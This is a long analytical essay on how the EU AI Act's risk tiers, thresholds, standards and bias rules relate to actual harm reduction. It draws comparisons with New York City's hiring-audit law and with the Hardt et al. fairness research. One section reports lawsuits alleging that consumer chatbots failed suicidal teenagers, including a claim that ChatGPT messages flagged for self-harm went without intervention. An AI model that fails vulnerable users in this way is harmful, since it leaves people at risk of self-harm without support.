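"Probabilistic thresholds" could describe any of these rows. The phrase could even refer to the model's own cut-off, such as approving everyone with an estimated chance of repaying of at least 90%, although testing a system against its own setting would be odd.

A provider must set the threshold before the test, so it cannot simply relax it after a failure. But Article 9(8) also provides for testing during development, which weakens this protection. A provider could learn from early tests that the model refuses about 8% of reliable self-employed applicants, set the threshold at 10%, and then run the final test.

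A market surveillance authority could object that a 10% error rate does not suit the purpose of a credit model, but it would have to argue from the circumstances because the Act gives no figure. Legislators had a reason to leave one out, because the same sentence covers credit models, exam scoring, border checks and safety components in lifts, and an error rate that suits one could be absurd for another. Some researchers would still like the law to set limits for particular uses.

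### Declared accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, so a bank choosing between two credit models should at least have figures to compare.

Accuracy can be a poor guide to harm. The earlier credit model wrongly refuses 300 of 10,000 applicants and approves 100 loans that default, and these 400 errors give it an accuracy of 96%. A model with 100 wrong refusals and 300 defaults would also be 96% accurate. But at €1,000 per wrong refusal and €5,000 per default, the bank's expected loss would be €160 per application instead of €80. Applicants might well prefer the second model, since it turns away fewer reliable people. A provider may declare a more informative metric, but Article 15 does not specify one.

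To fill this gap, the Commission must only "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. In the meantime, inspectors will have to use judgement. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists the suitability of a system's accuracy thresholds among the points that need a contextual assessment. For example, an inspector can simply check whether a system has an alert for unusual behaviour, but has to judge in context whether 96% accuracy is enough.

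A robust system keeps working when something goes wrong. Article 15 covers errors and faults, such as a missing income figure, and deliberate attacks, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects these legal requirements to machine-learning researchers' terms, so that technical solutions will also help with compliance. For the credit model, an engineer could report how many more reliable applicants it refuses when 5% of the income figures are missing. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but it sets no target for that number.

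Some providers will have trouble getting the information they need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank's developers and compliance staff on software that ranks job applicants using another company's language model. The provider of the recruitment software is responsible for meeting Articles 9 to 15, but the language model's developer may keep its technical details secret. The provider can still count the finished system's mistakes, but it will have much less information to help explain them.

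### How many requirements address AI risks directly

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues counted how many of the requirements concern failures specific to AI systems. All the researchers work at Siemens, and two are also at the Technical University of Munich.

They split Articles 8 to 15 into separate obligations, using the numbered points and verbs such as "shall" and "may", and got 111 candidates. They then removed four from Article 8, which only requires compliance with the articles after it, along with seven permissions, six statements about bodies such as the Commission or about the Act itself, and seven that only introduce other requirements. This left 87 obligations.

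Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the 87 requirements into three categories: those that address an AI-specific source of risk, such as biased training data; those that prescribe a process, such as setting up a risk management system; and those that call for a document. A vote weighted by the raters' confidence decided each requirement's final category.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
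|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: instructions and transparency | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

The 31% does not measure the share of requirements that reduce harm. All 18 requirements in Article 9 count as process, including the ones on test thresholds and acceptable residual risk, where the Act comes closest to how engineers think. The count also weights every requirement equally, so the duty to print the provider's contact details counts as much as the duty to make the residual risk acceptable.

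The percentage is also uncertain because the raters disagreed on some requirements. Schnitzer and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. It was 0.69 overall but 0.61 for the AI-specific category, the lowest value that counts as "substantial" on a common scale. For that category, one pair of raters reached only 0.46 on a two-person version of the measure. These figures may overstate agreement, because the raters had practised on 21 of the 87 requirements in the final set, discussing them and revising the instructions until they agreed well enough.

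If a looser rule had counted every requirement in which at least one rater saw an AI-specific risk, the share would have been much higher, at 51% (44 of 87).

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the raters share an employer and similar training, so their agreement shows only that they applied the instructions consistently, not that they classified the requirements correctly. Lawyers might have classified them differently. The analysis also uses the Act as originally published, before the July 2026 amendments, and leaves out the prohibitions, the recitals and the rules for general-purpose models.

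The researchers used the raters' notes to list 40 AI-specific sources of risk, ranging from inaccurate data labels to staff who rely too heavily on the system. They found that the requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift, the problem that a recession would cause for the credit model. Article 9 covers every known or reasonably foreseeable risk, so the 40 sources are a minimum and a provider still cannot ignore distribution shift.

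Process and documentation can also reduce harm indirectly. Suppose an engineer finds from the logs that the credit model refuses everyone whose file lacks a postcode. Logging did not prevent those refusals, but the engineer can now fix the fault. A threshold set in advance is also of little use unless someone has recorded it.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) supports this view. It translates the Act's requirements into practical checks, which are either tests of how a system behaves or controls on how an organisation works. It treats the two as complementary, because controls make people accountable and decisions traceable, while tests supply evidence about performance. Five of the seven checks for robustness and safety are tests, but all seven for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over from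 the system. An organisation could therefore pass every oversight check without measuring how many of the system's mistakes its staff catch.

The indirect benefit also depends on someone acting on what they find in the records. A provider could keep perfect logs, discover the postcode fault, and still decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What makes residual risk acceptable

Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk be "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't define "acceptable" or say who makes that judgement, although in practice the provider will make it first. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it cannot eliminate, and give the organisation using the system the information it needs and, where appropriate, training.

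The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024) considered this unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They preferred the Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and the weighing of costs and benefits. The final Article 9(5) omits both "as far as possible" and the Parliament's reference to reasonableness. Providers need to look only for reasonably foreseeable risks, but how far they must reduce the risks they find is still open to argument.

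Suppose wrong refusals by the credit model cost applicants €300,000 a year, and the provider could add three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Second look at borderline refusals | €50,000 | €120,000 |
| Better data on self-employed applicants | €60,000 | €40,000 |
| Specialist review of every refusal | €900,000 | €60,000 |

Reasonableness can be read, as in negligence law, to mean that a provider must take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Only the second look meets this test, so €180,000 of harm remains.

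The stricter British principle that Novelli and colleagues borrowed, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), lets the provider reject a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Better data costs one and a half times the harm it prevents, which is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the provider would add it too and leave €140,000 of harm. The specialist review costs 15 times the harm it prevents, which most people would call grossly disproportionate. A literal reading of "as far as possible" would require all three safeguards and leave €80,000 of harm.

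These rules all determine when a provider may stop adding safeguards, but they do not set a maximum for the harm that remains. A product whose risks are hard to reduce could therefore satisfy ALARP while doing far more harm than a competing product.

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) defends the ALARP reading and applies it to the tiers. On this account, prohibited practices carry risks that no reasonable safeguard could make tolerable. High-risk systems are tolerable only once the provider has reduced their risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and a provider that cannot reach an acceptable level of risk even with state-of-the-art measures should not release the system. The acceptable level falls as technology improves, so a bias that nobody knows how to remove might be acceptable today but not after a remedy has become common practice.

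This fits the Act's references to the state of the art, but Article 9 does not mention ALARP or gross disproportion. The paper also equates ALARP with "as far as possible", a phrase that Article 15 still uses about systems that keep learning after release and could reinforce their own biases. Equating the two seems hasty, because they give different answers about the specialist review in the example, and "as far as possible" is hard to apply in large part because it could require unlimited precautions.

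A broader version of proportionality would also count the system's benefits. Software that helps doctors find tumours might then be allowed more residual risk than software that decides staff bonuses. EU law on medical devices explicitly allows manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits to patients. Article 9 has no such provision, which is a good reason to doubt that a provider may offset harm with benefits. Supporters of the broader reading can reply that the Act also aims to support innovation, and that a safeguard is hardly "appropriate" if it makes a valuable system useless.

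These comparisons are easiest when both sides are measured in euros, but harms to rights often are not. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* therefore measures some residual harm against legal standards instead. Bias that leads to systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable because it conflicts with the right to equal treatment. A provider could not defend it just by citing the cost of a remedy.

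ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) is perhaps the easiest reading to defend for changes to a system's design, because "in as far as technically feasible" suggests that providers must reduce risk further than a simple cost-benefit test would require. The Act supports several readings of how to make the final judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that such judgements need civic legitimacy, which they define as detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected.

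### The harmonised standards so far

EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act has only one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, which covers quality management. The European standards bodies announced it in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

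EN 18286 supports Article 17, according to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body. Article 17 covers the provider's quality management system and is not one of the seven articles above. The other standards are still in development, so providers have no harmonised standard to follow when they set test thresholds or decide whether a residual risk is acceptable.

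The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, should eventually help with both. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that a version was finished in December 2025 and sent to the Commission. The standards bodies released a draft for comment in May 2026. In Germany, public consultation ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

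The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers set the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk through separate processes. The draft lists the policy behind these criteria under management responsibilities, so the choice is not left to engineers alone.

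An annex covers the objective evidence for a provider's criteria. The draft defines such evidence as data that supports the existence or truth of something. "Objective" may be less demanding than it sounds, because the data can come from "other means" as well as from observation, measurement or testing.

The draft describes risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in terms of probability and severity. According to the trade union newsletter, it explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. Another annex discusses how the protection of rights varies and how to set criteria for interference with them. Both annexes are "informative", which in a standard means they offer guidance but impose no requirements.

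If the final version of the standard keeps this approach, two providers with identical credit models could both follow it and still set different limits. One might accept wrongly refusing 4% of reliable self-employed applicants, and the other 10%. Each would need evidence for its choice, and an authority could challenge that choice, but the standard would contain no number for settling the dispute.

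The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, anticipated this problem in its analysis of EU standardisation policy. It concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions that the requirements raise. Most of the experts it consulted also saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

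These concerns make it easier to defend a standard without risk levels, since a technical committee has no obvious authority to decide how much discrimination or injury a society should accept. A provider's management has even less authority, and it has a commercial interest in the decision.

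## Where compliance and harm reduction come apart

Two providers can follow the same draft standard and still accept different amounts of harm. A provider may even have heavy duties for a product that harms almost nobody, or light duties for one that harms many people. It may fulfill every duty without preventing any harm, or the law may forbid a method that would prevent some.

The EU's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so no study can yet show whether they reduce harm. The available evidence comes from attempts to classify real products, lawsuits over chatbots, a hiring law in New York City and an experiment with bank and HR staff.

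### Heavy duties on systems that do little harm

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the EU was right to regulate AI by risk but did not really do so. He objects that Annex III settles the risk of a typical use in advance and that nobody then assesses the particular system. A tool that only finds duplicate records or polishes language can fall under a listed use, and its provider must then show that it qualifies for the filter. He also objects that legislators drew up the list with little empirical evidence and without separately weighing benefits. Ebers discloses support from CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, which would gain from lighter rules, but he presents the views as his own. Readers can check most of the argument against the text of the Act.

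Suppose a village lender builds its own credit model and uses it on 50 applications a year. At the earlier figure of €80 per application, the model's expected loss is €4,000 a year. A 2021 study for the Commission, quoted in the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), estimated the first-year cost of compliance at €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees and one product. The lower figure is 54 times the expected loss. The €80 covers only the lender's losses, but if applicants lost ten times as much, compliance would still cost several times more than the harm.

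If a vendor instead builds the model and sells it to 500 such lenders, its cost comes to €432 per lender, against an expected loss of €4,000 each. The same duties can therefore be wasteful for one provider and sensible for another.

How often the law overreaches in this way is much harder to establish. In March 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies use in functions such as purchasing, marketing and accounting. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) reports these results:

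| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%. Most of the doubts concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. For example, the researchers could not tell whether a company acts on behalf of the police when it looks for money laundering because the law requires it to.

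The 40% figure no longer describes the Act. The study used drafts from before the filter existed, as the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges, and some systems were unclear only because their public descriptions were too thin. appliedAI reported that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk, judging by its discussions with EU institutions. The Commission's draft guidelines have since answered the money-laundering question, at least for a firm acting on its own behalf. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines' list of examples is not exhaustive, so other doubts will remain.

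The 2026 study covers 628 German AI startups and 2,451 uses of their products. Its researchers classified the uses with the help of a language model, followed by legal review. They could not classify 69 startups, and judged 25.4% of the other 559 to be high-risk, 26.3% to have transparency duties and 48.3% to be low-risk. The appliedAI Institute concludes that the Commission's high-risk estimate of 5% to 15% does not hold for German startups.

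That conclusion compares two different things. The Commission estimated the share of applications, while the study labels each startup by its riskiest use, and the startups averaged about 3.9 uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, the share of startups with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.07)^3.9 ≈ 25%

So the result is consistent with a share of uses well inside the Commission's range. High-risk uses probably cluster in the same startups. If they do, the true share of uses is higher than 7%, but the startup figure alone is not enough to determine how much higher.

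The two studies show that many products may fall into the high-risk tier and that classifying them is difficult, but neither measured harm. Ebers goes further and argues, using examples, that many of those products do little harm.

The difficulty persisted after the Act was finalized. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 practitioners at a large industrial company a web tool that led them through the final Act's classification rules as a series of questions. They watched 11 participants use it and logged how the other 67 used it alone. Participants had trouble with legal definitions and the Act's scope, though explanations and worked examples helped.

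Uncertainty about how to apply the rules can itself cause harm if it leads companies to drop useful products. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. Companies generally supported the risk-based approach but struggled to apply it. The reactions mentioned ranged from avoiding high-risk products to calculated non-compliance. The German AI Association supported the study. Interviews with 15 organisations are too few to show how common either reaction is.

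Defenders of the list can reply that every general rule covers some harmless cases. A speed limit applies even to careful drivers on empty roads, because the police cannot assess each driver's skill. An authority that assessed each credit model would have to wait for loss data and guard against risk hacking. The duties can also be lighter for simpler systems, since Article 14 ties human oversight to the system's risks and autonomy.

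Ebers agrees with Yeung and Bygrave that rights violations do not fit on a sliding scale, yet he wants the Commission to weigh a system's benefits against its risks, including risks to rights. Under his narrower proposal, which avoids this conflict, the Commission would base changes to the list and the filter on evidence and publish its method. It could do that without assessing every product, but it would have to collect the evidence first, and in 2021 it admitted that robust data on harm from AI was scarce.

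### Consumer chatbots and self-harm

A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would probably be a medical device in the EU. If the medical-device rules required an outside body to check it, it would also be a high-risk system. A chatbot sold as a friend, or as a general assistant, normally has only transparency duties as a system, though separate rules may cover the model behind it. The same depressed person might type the same messages into either one, but the two products are in different tiers because their providers stated different purposes.

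Some harms attributed to consumer chatbots are as grave as any in Annex III. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his ChatGPT messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

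These cases show that vulnerable teenagers confided in chatbots and that serious failures may have followed, but not that the chatbots caused the deaths. A settlement is not a finding about cause, and a complaint contains one side's allegations. Both cases are also American, so they are evidence about a kind of product, not about how the EU Act performed.

They do cast doubt on whether telling people that they are dealing with AI, as Article 50 requires, addresses the danger. Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up, but someone can know that a companion is software and still depend on it.

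In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. This is only a rough measure of how many people could be affected, because it counts people in distress, not people ChatGPT harmed, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them.

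The company also tested an updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It judged that 91% of the responses met its standards, up from 77% for the previous version. If the scoring is sound, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. The transparency tier did not require that test or set a limit on the result.

Consumer chatbots are still regulated in Europe. Article 5's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability can apply to them, although an authority would have to show more than a careless answer. Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion app Replika from using Italians' data in 2023, citing risks to minors, and fined its developer €5 million in 2025. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and medically recognised psychological damage. A family in a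 case like the Raines' could then claim compensation for a defective product, whatever the product's risk tier.

California regulated the harm more directly, without needing to rank all AI systems. Its companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to keep a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and to refer users to crisis services, and it lets people injured by a violation sue.

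These other laws are the strongest argument for a light tier, since one statute need not address every harm. But they are less effective at preventing harm. Liability compensates a family after a death, and it deters a company only to the extent that the company expects to lose in court. Ebers is mainly worried about overregulation, but he also objects to the steep drop in duties below the high-risk tier. He points to health-related AI that does not qualify as a medical device but can still affect patients' bodies and minds.

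Sorting recorded AI incidents by the tier of the system involved could reveal more such gaps, but the raw totals could easily mislead. Suppose that 60 of 100 incidents involve lightly regulated systems, but these make up 900 of the 1,000 systems in use. The lighter tiers then have about 7 incidents per 100 systems, against 40 per 100 in the high-risk tier, so the law would have picked out the riskier systems even though most incidents happened elsewhere. Incident databases also depend heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover a teenager's death than a credit model's wrongful refusal, where the applicant may never learn that a model was involved.

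### New York City's hiring audits

New York City already regulates hiring tools in some of the ways the EU plans to. *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

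The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as the rate at which a tool selects people in one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

In an invented example, 400 men and 400 women apply for jobs.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
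|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 100 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 80 | 20% | 0.80 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool under this law, though the employer might lose a case under ordinary discrimination law.

A tool with a good impact ratio can also do harm. Suppose 100 of the men and 100 of the women are qualified. A tool picks the 100 qualified men, then picks 100 women at random. Both selection rates are 25% and the impact ratio is 1.00, but only about 25 of the selected women are qualified, and the tool has rejected about 75 qualified women. An engineer comparing error rates between men and women would notice this.

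For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare how many people in each group score above the median. If 200 men and 200 women score above it, the ratio is again 1.00. An employer that interviews only the top 40 candidates could still end up interviewing 36 men and 4 women.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely leave it to the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick et al. (2025) studied all 44 audit reports they could find by early November 2024. They note that even some auditors who carry out these audits say the audits are not full evaluations of a hiring tool.

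Few employers published audit reports or the required notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tool does not influence decisions enough to be covered, a judgement the law largely leaves to them. An outsider cannot tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, which explains the study's title. An employer whose audit went badly also has a reason to decide its tool is out of scope, so the published ratios may be better than those of the average tool.

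The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department handled complaints badly. It also struggled to spot violations when employers had not disclosed their use of AI (Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), which is a serious weakness because the law relies on disclosure.

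The department had reviewed 32 companies. Langley (2026) reports in *NYC Local Law 144*, an audit vendor's page, that the department flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. Another vendor page, Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144*, says the department found no violations. The two pages may be counting differently, since a suspected problem is not yet a violation. The consultants Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

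This evidence shows low visible compliance and weak enforcement. Hiring may still have become fairer, because none of these studies compared hiring before and after the law. Some employers may have dropped a biased tool to avoid publishing its results, which would have reduced harm without leaving an audit to find. But the impact ratio examples show how an employer could meet every duty in the law and still reject as many qualified women as before.

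The EU Act demands more than New York's law. A provider must manage risks as well as report them, and must register a system with a listed use even if the provider relies on the filter. European inspectors will have a list to start from, which New York's lacked. The list will still omit any provider that decides its product has no listed use, so part of New York's problem could recur.

### Whether human overseers correct discrimination

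The EU Act also relies on people to catch a system's mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well they do this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). It had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that the researchers had designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated by gender.

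Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they used the generic system. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, though their own prejudices still influenced what they decided. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

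A hypothetical case shows why following both systems equally is a problem. Suppose 10 of a system's 100 recommendations are discriminatory, and a reviewer who can't tell which ones rejects 20 of the 100. On average, the reviewer rejects 2 discriminatory recommendations, lets 8 through, and overturns 18 sound ones. The bank has a human in the loop and a record of 20 interventions, which an inspector who reads only the records could mistake for vigorous oversight.

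The experiment is good evidence that adding a person does not reliably remove discrimination. It is weaker evidence against Article 14, which requires designs that discourage overreliance. A separate rule requires the organisation using the system to assign people with the necessary competence and training to oversee it. The participants were professionals, but they had not been trained on this system. Training might have helped, particularly if it had shown them what the discrimination looked like.

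Training reviewers also has limits, because a reviewer sees one application at a time and discrimination is often visible only across many. If a model refuses 8% of reliable women and 3% of reliable men, no single refusal reveals the gap, so someone has to add up the results. In this experiment, a fairer system helped where human review had not. A bank that wants less discrimination may do better to spend on the model first, though Article 14 would still require human oversight.

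### Different thresholds for different groups

A developer who tries to remove a gap in error rates between groups can come into conflict with discrimination law. Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 600. Among 1,000 reliable applicants from the ethnic majority, 50 score below 600, so the bank wrongly refuses 5%. Among 1,000 reliable applicants from a minority, whose credit records are shorter, 150 score below 600, or 15%. The engineers find that lowering the threshold to 560 for the minority would reduce its rate to 5%.

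| | Single threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 600 | 600 |
| Minority threshold | 600 | 560 |
| Reliable majority applicants refused | 5% | 5% |
| Reliable minority applicants refused | 15% | 5% |

The change gives loans to 100 more reliable people. Suppose it also approves 25 more loans that default. If each default costs the bank €5,000 and each wrong refusal costs it €1,000 in lost profit, the bank is €25,000 worse off. If each wrong refusal also costs the applicant €1,000, the combined loss to the bank and applicants falls by €75,000. The highest rate of wrong refusals in any group falls from 15% to 5%.

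In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) calculated thresholds like these for American credit scores. They found that a lender would keep 92.8% of the highest possible profit if it gave reliable borrowers of every race the same chance of approval, and 99.3% if it used one threshold for everybody.

But if two people each score 580 and differ only in ethnic origin, the bank now lends to the one from the minority and refuses the one from the majority. In EU law this looks like direct discrimination, which has almost no general justification when it concerns race or ethnic origin. The single threshold would at most be indirect discrimination, a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage. A bank may defend such a rule if it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. The single threshold may therefore be easier to defend in court, even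 though it wrongly refuses more people.

EU law allows some "positive action" to make up for a group's disadvantages. However, the Court of Justice has been wary of automatic preferences, and a threshold that applies to everyone in a group is almost entirely automatic. No court appears to have decided whether such a threshold is legal in a credit model, so its illegality is a reasonable inference rather than an established fact.

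The same conflict arose in the United States before modern machine learning. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, ranked people's aptitude-test scores within their own racial group. In *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), a National Research Council committee found that the test predicted job performance only modestly and that its errors fell more heavily on capable minority applicants. The committee recommended keeping a form of adjustment. Congress instead banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

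The European Court of Justice reached a comparable result on insurance in the 2011 Test-Achats case. It struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though the exemption applied only where accurate statistics supported the difference.

There are serious reasons for rules like these. The applicant refused with a score of 580 has a complaint, and hearing that error rates are now equal across groups doesn't help them. A rule against using ethnic origin also restrains lenders who have worse motives than this bank and are less honest with statistics. A legislator may reasonably prefer a firm rule that sometimes blocks a good correction to a flexible one that a biased lender could exploit.

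The bank has other options, such as adding records of rent payments so that one threshold works better for people with short credit histories. Engineers can also use group data in training but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) found in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that such a model can favour people who merely resemble the disadvantaged group on other features, and may pass over members of the group who do not. Separate thresholds explicitly treat groups differently, but they help the people they are meant to help.

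### Sensitive data for bias testing

The bank could not have found the gap between 5% and 15% without knowing applicants' ethnic origin. EU data protection law restricts the use of this information, along with data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so a bank can compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses in detail the exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act. The exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, so a bank that bought its credit model could not rely on it, and neither could the provider of a lower-tier system.

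The July 2026 amendments deleted Article 10(5) and put a wider exception in a new Article 4a. Organisations that use high-risk systems can now process sensitive data to find and correct bias, and so can providers and users of other AI systems and models. Providers of high-risk systems can start preparing before their duties begin. The European Union attached these conditions:

- no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job
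- technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, under strict controls
- no other party receives or sees the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- its records explain why it needed the data

Article 4a permits the newly included organisations to test for bias but explicitly does not oblige them to. A bank that uses someone else's model can therefore choose whether to look for the gap. A cautious lawyer might advise against looking, since a documented gap that the bank fails to fix could help an applicant who sues. We don't know whether banks will reason this way, but the exception does not discourage it. From December 2027, Article 10 will require providers of new high-risk models to examine their data for bias.

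The conditions could also hinder good testing. If no other party may see the data, a bank cannot simply send it to an outside auditor, which is roughly what New York's law expects employers to do. If the bank deletes the data after correcting a bias, it may have to collect it again to find out whether the bias has returned. Even with permission to process ethnic data, the bank may not have any, because applicants may prefer, with some reason, not to state their origin on a loan form.

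That reluctance is part of the case for the restrictions. A file that links people's ethnic origin or health to their finances could do great damage if someone stole it or used it to exclude them. In their January 2026 opinion on the amendments, the EU's data protection authorities wanted this processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reported. An engineer who considers the restrictions pure obstruction is leaving out the harm from theft or misuse of the data, as happens when expected loss counts only wrong lending decisions.

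Article 4a probably does not make the separate thresholds lawful either. To apply them, the bank would need to know the ethnic origin of every new applicant for as long as it used the model. The exception covers detecting and correcting bias and provides for the data to be deleted afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent field on the loan form. Even if a regulator accepted the thresholds as a continuing correction, Article 4a only covers processing the data, so the bank would still have to justify refusing the applicant who scored 580.

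## General-purpose models: compute thresholds and capability tiers

The AI Act can classify a credit model or a hiring tool by its use because the provider can state what that use is. A large language model has no single use. One customer may build a loan assistant on it, another may build a recipe app, and a criminal may ask it to find weaknesses in a company's network. The developer does not know in advance how the model will be used, and would never list the criminal's use as an intended purpose.

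The Act therefore regulates the model separately from the systems that other companies build on it. The loan assistant is still a high-risk system. The model underneath is a general-purpose AI model, which Article 3(63) defines as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Most providers of such models must meet documentation and copyright requirements. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable class, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A systemic risk is roughly one that arises from a model's most advanced capabilities and could do widespread damage to public health, safety, rights or society.

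### Article 51 and the 10^25 presumption

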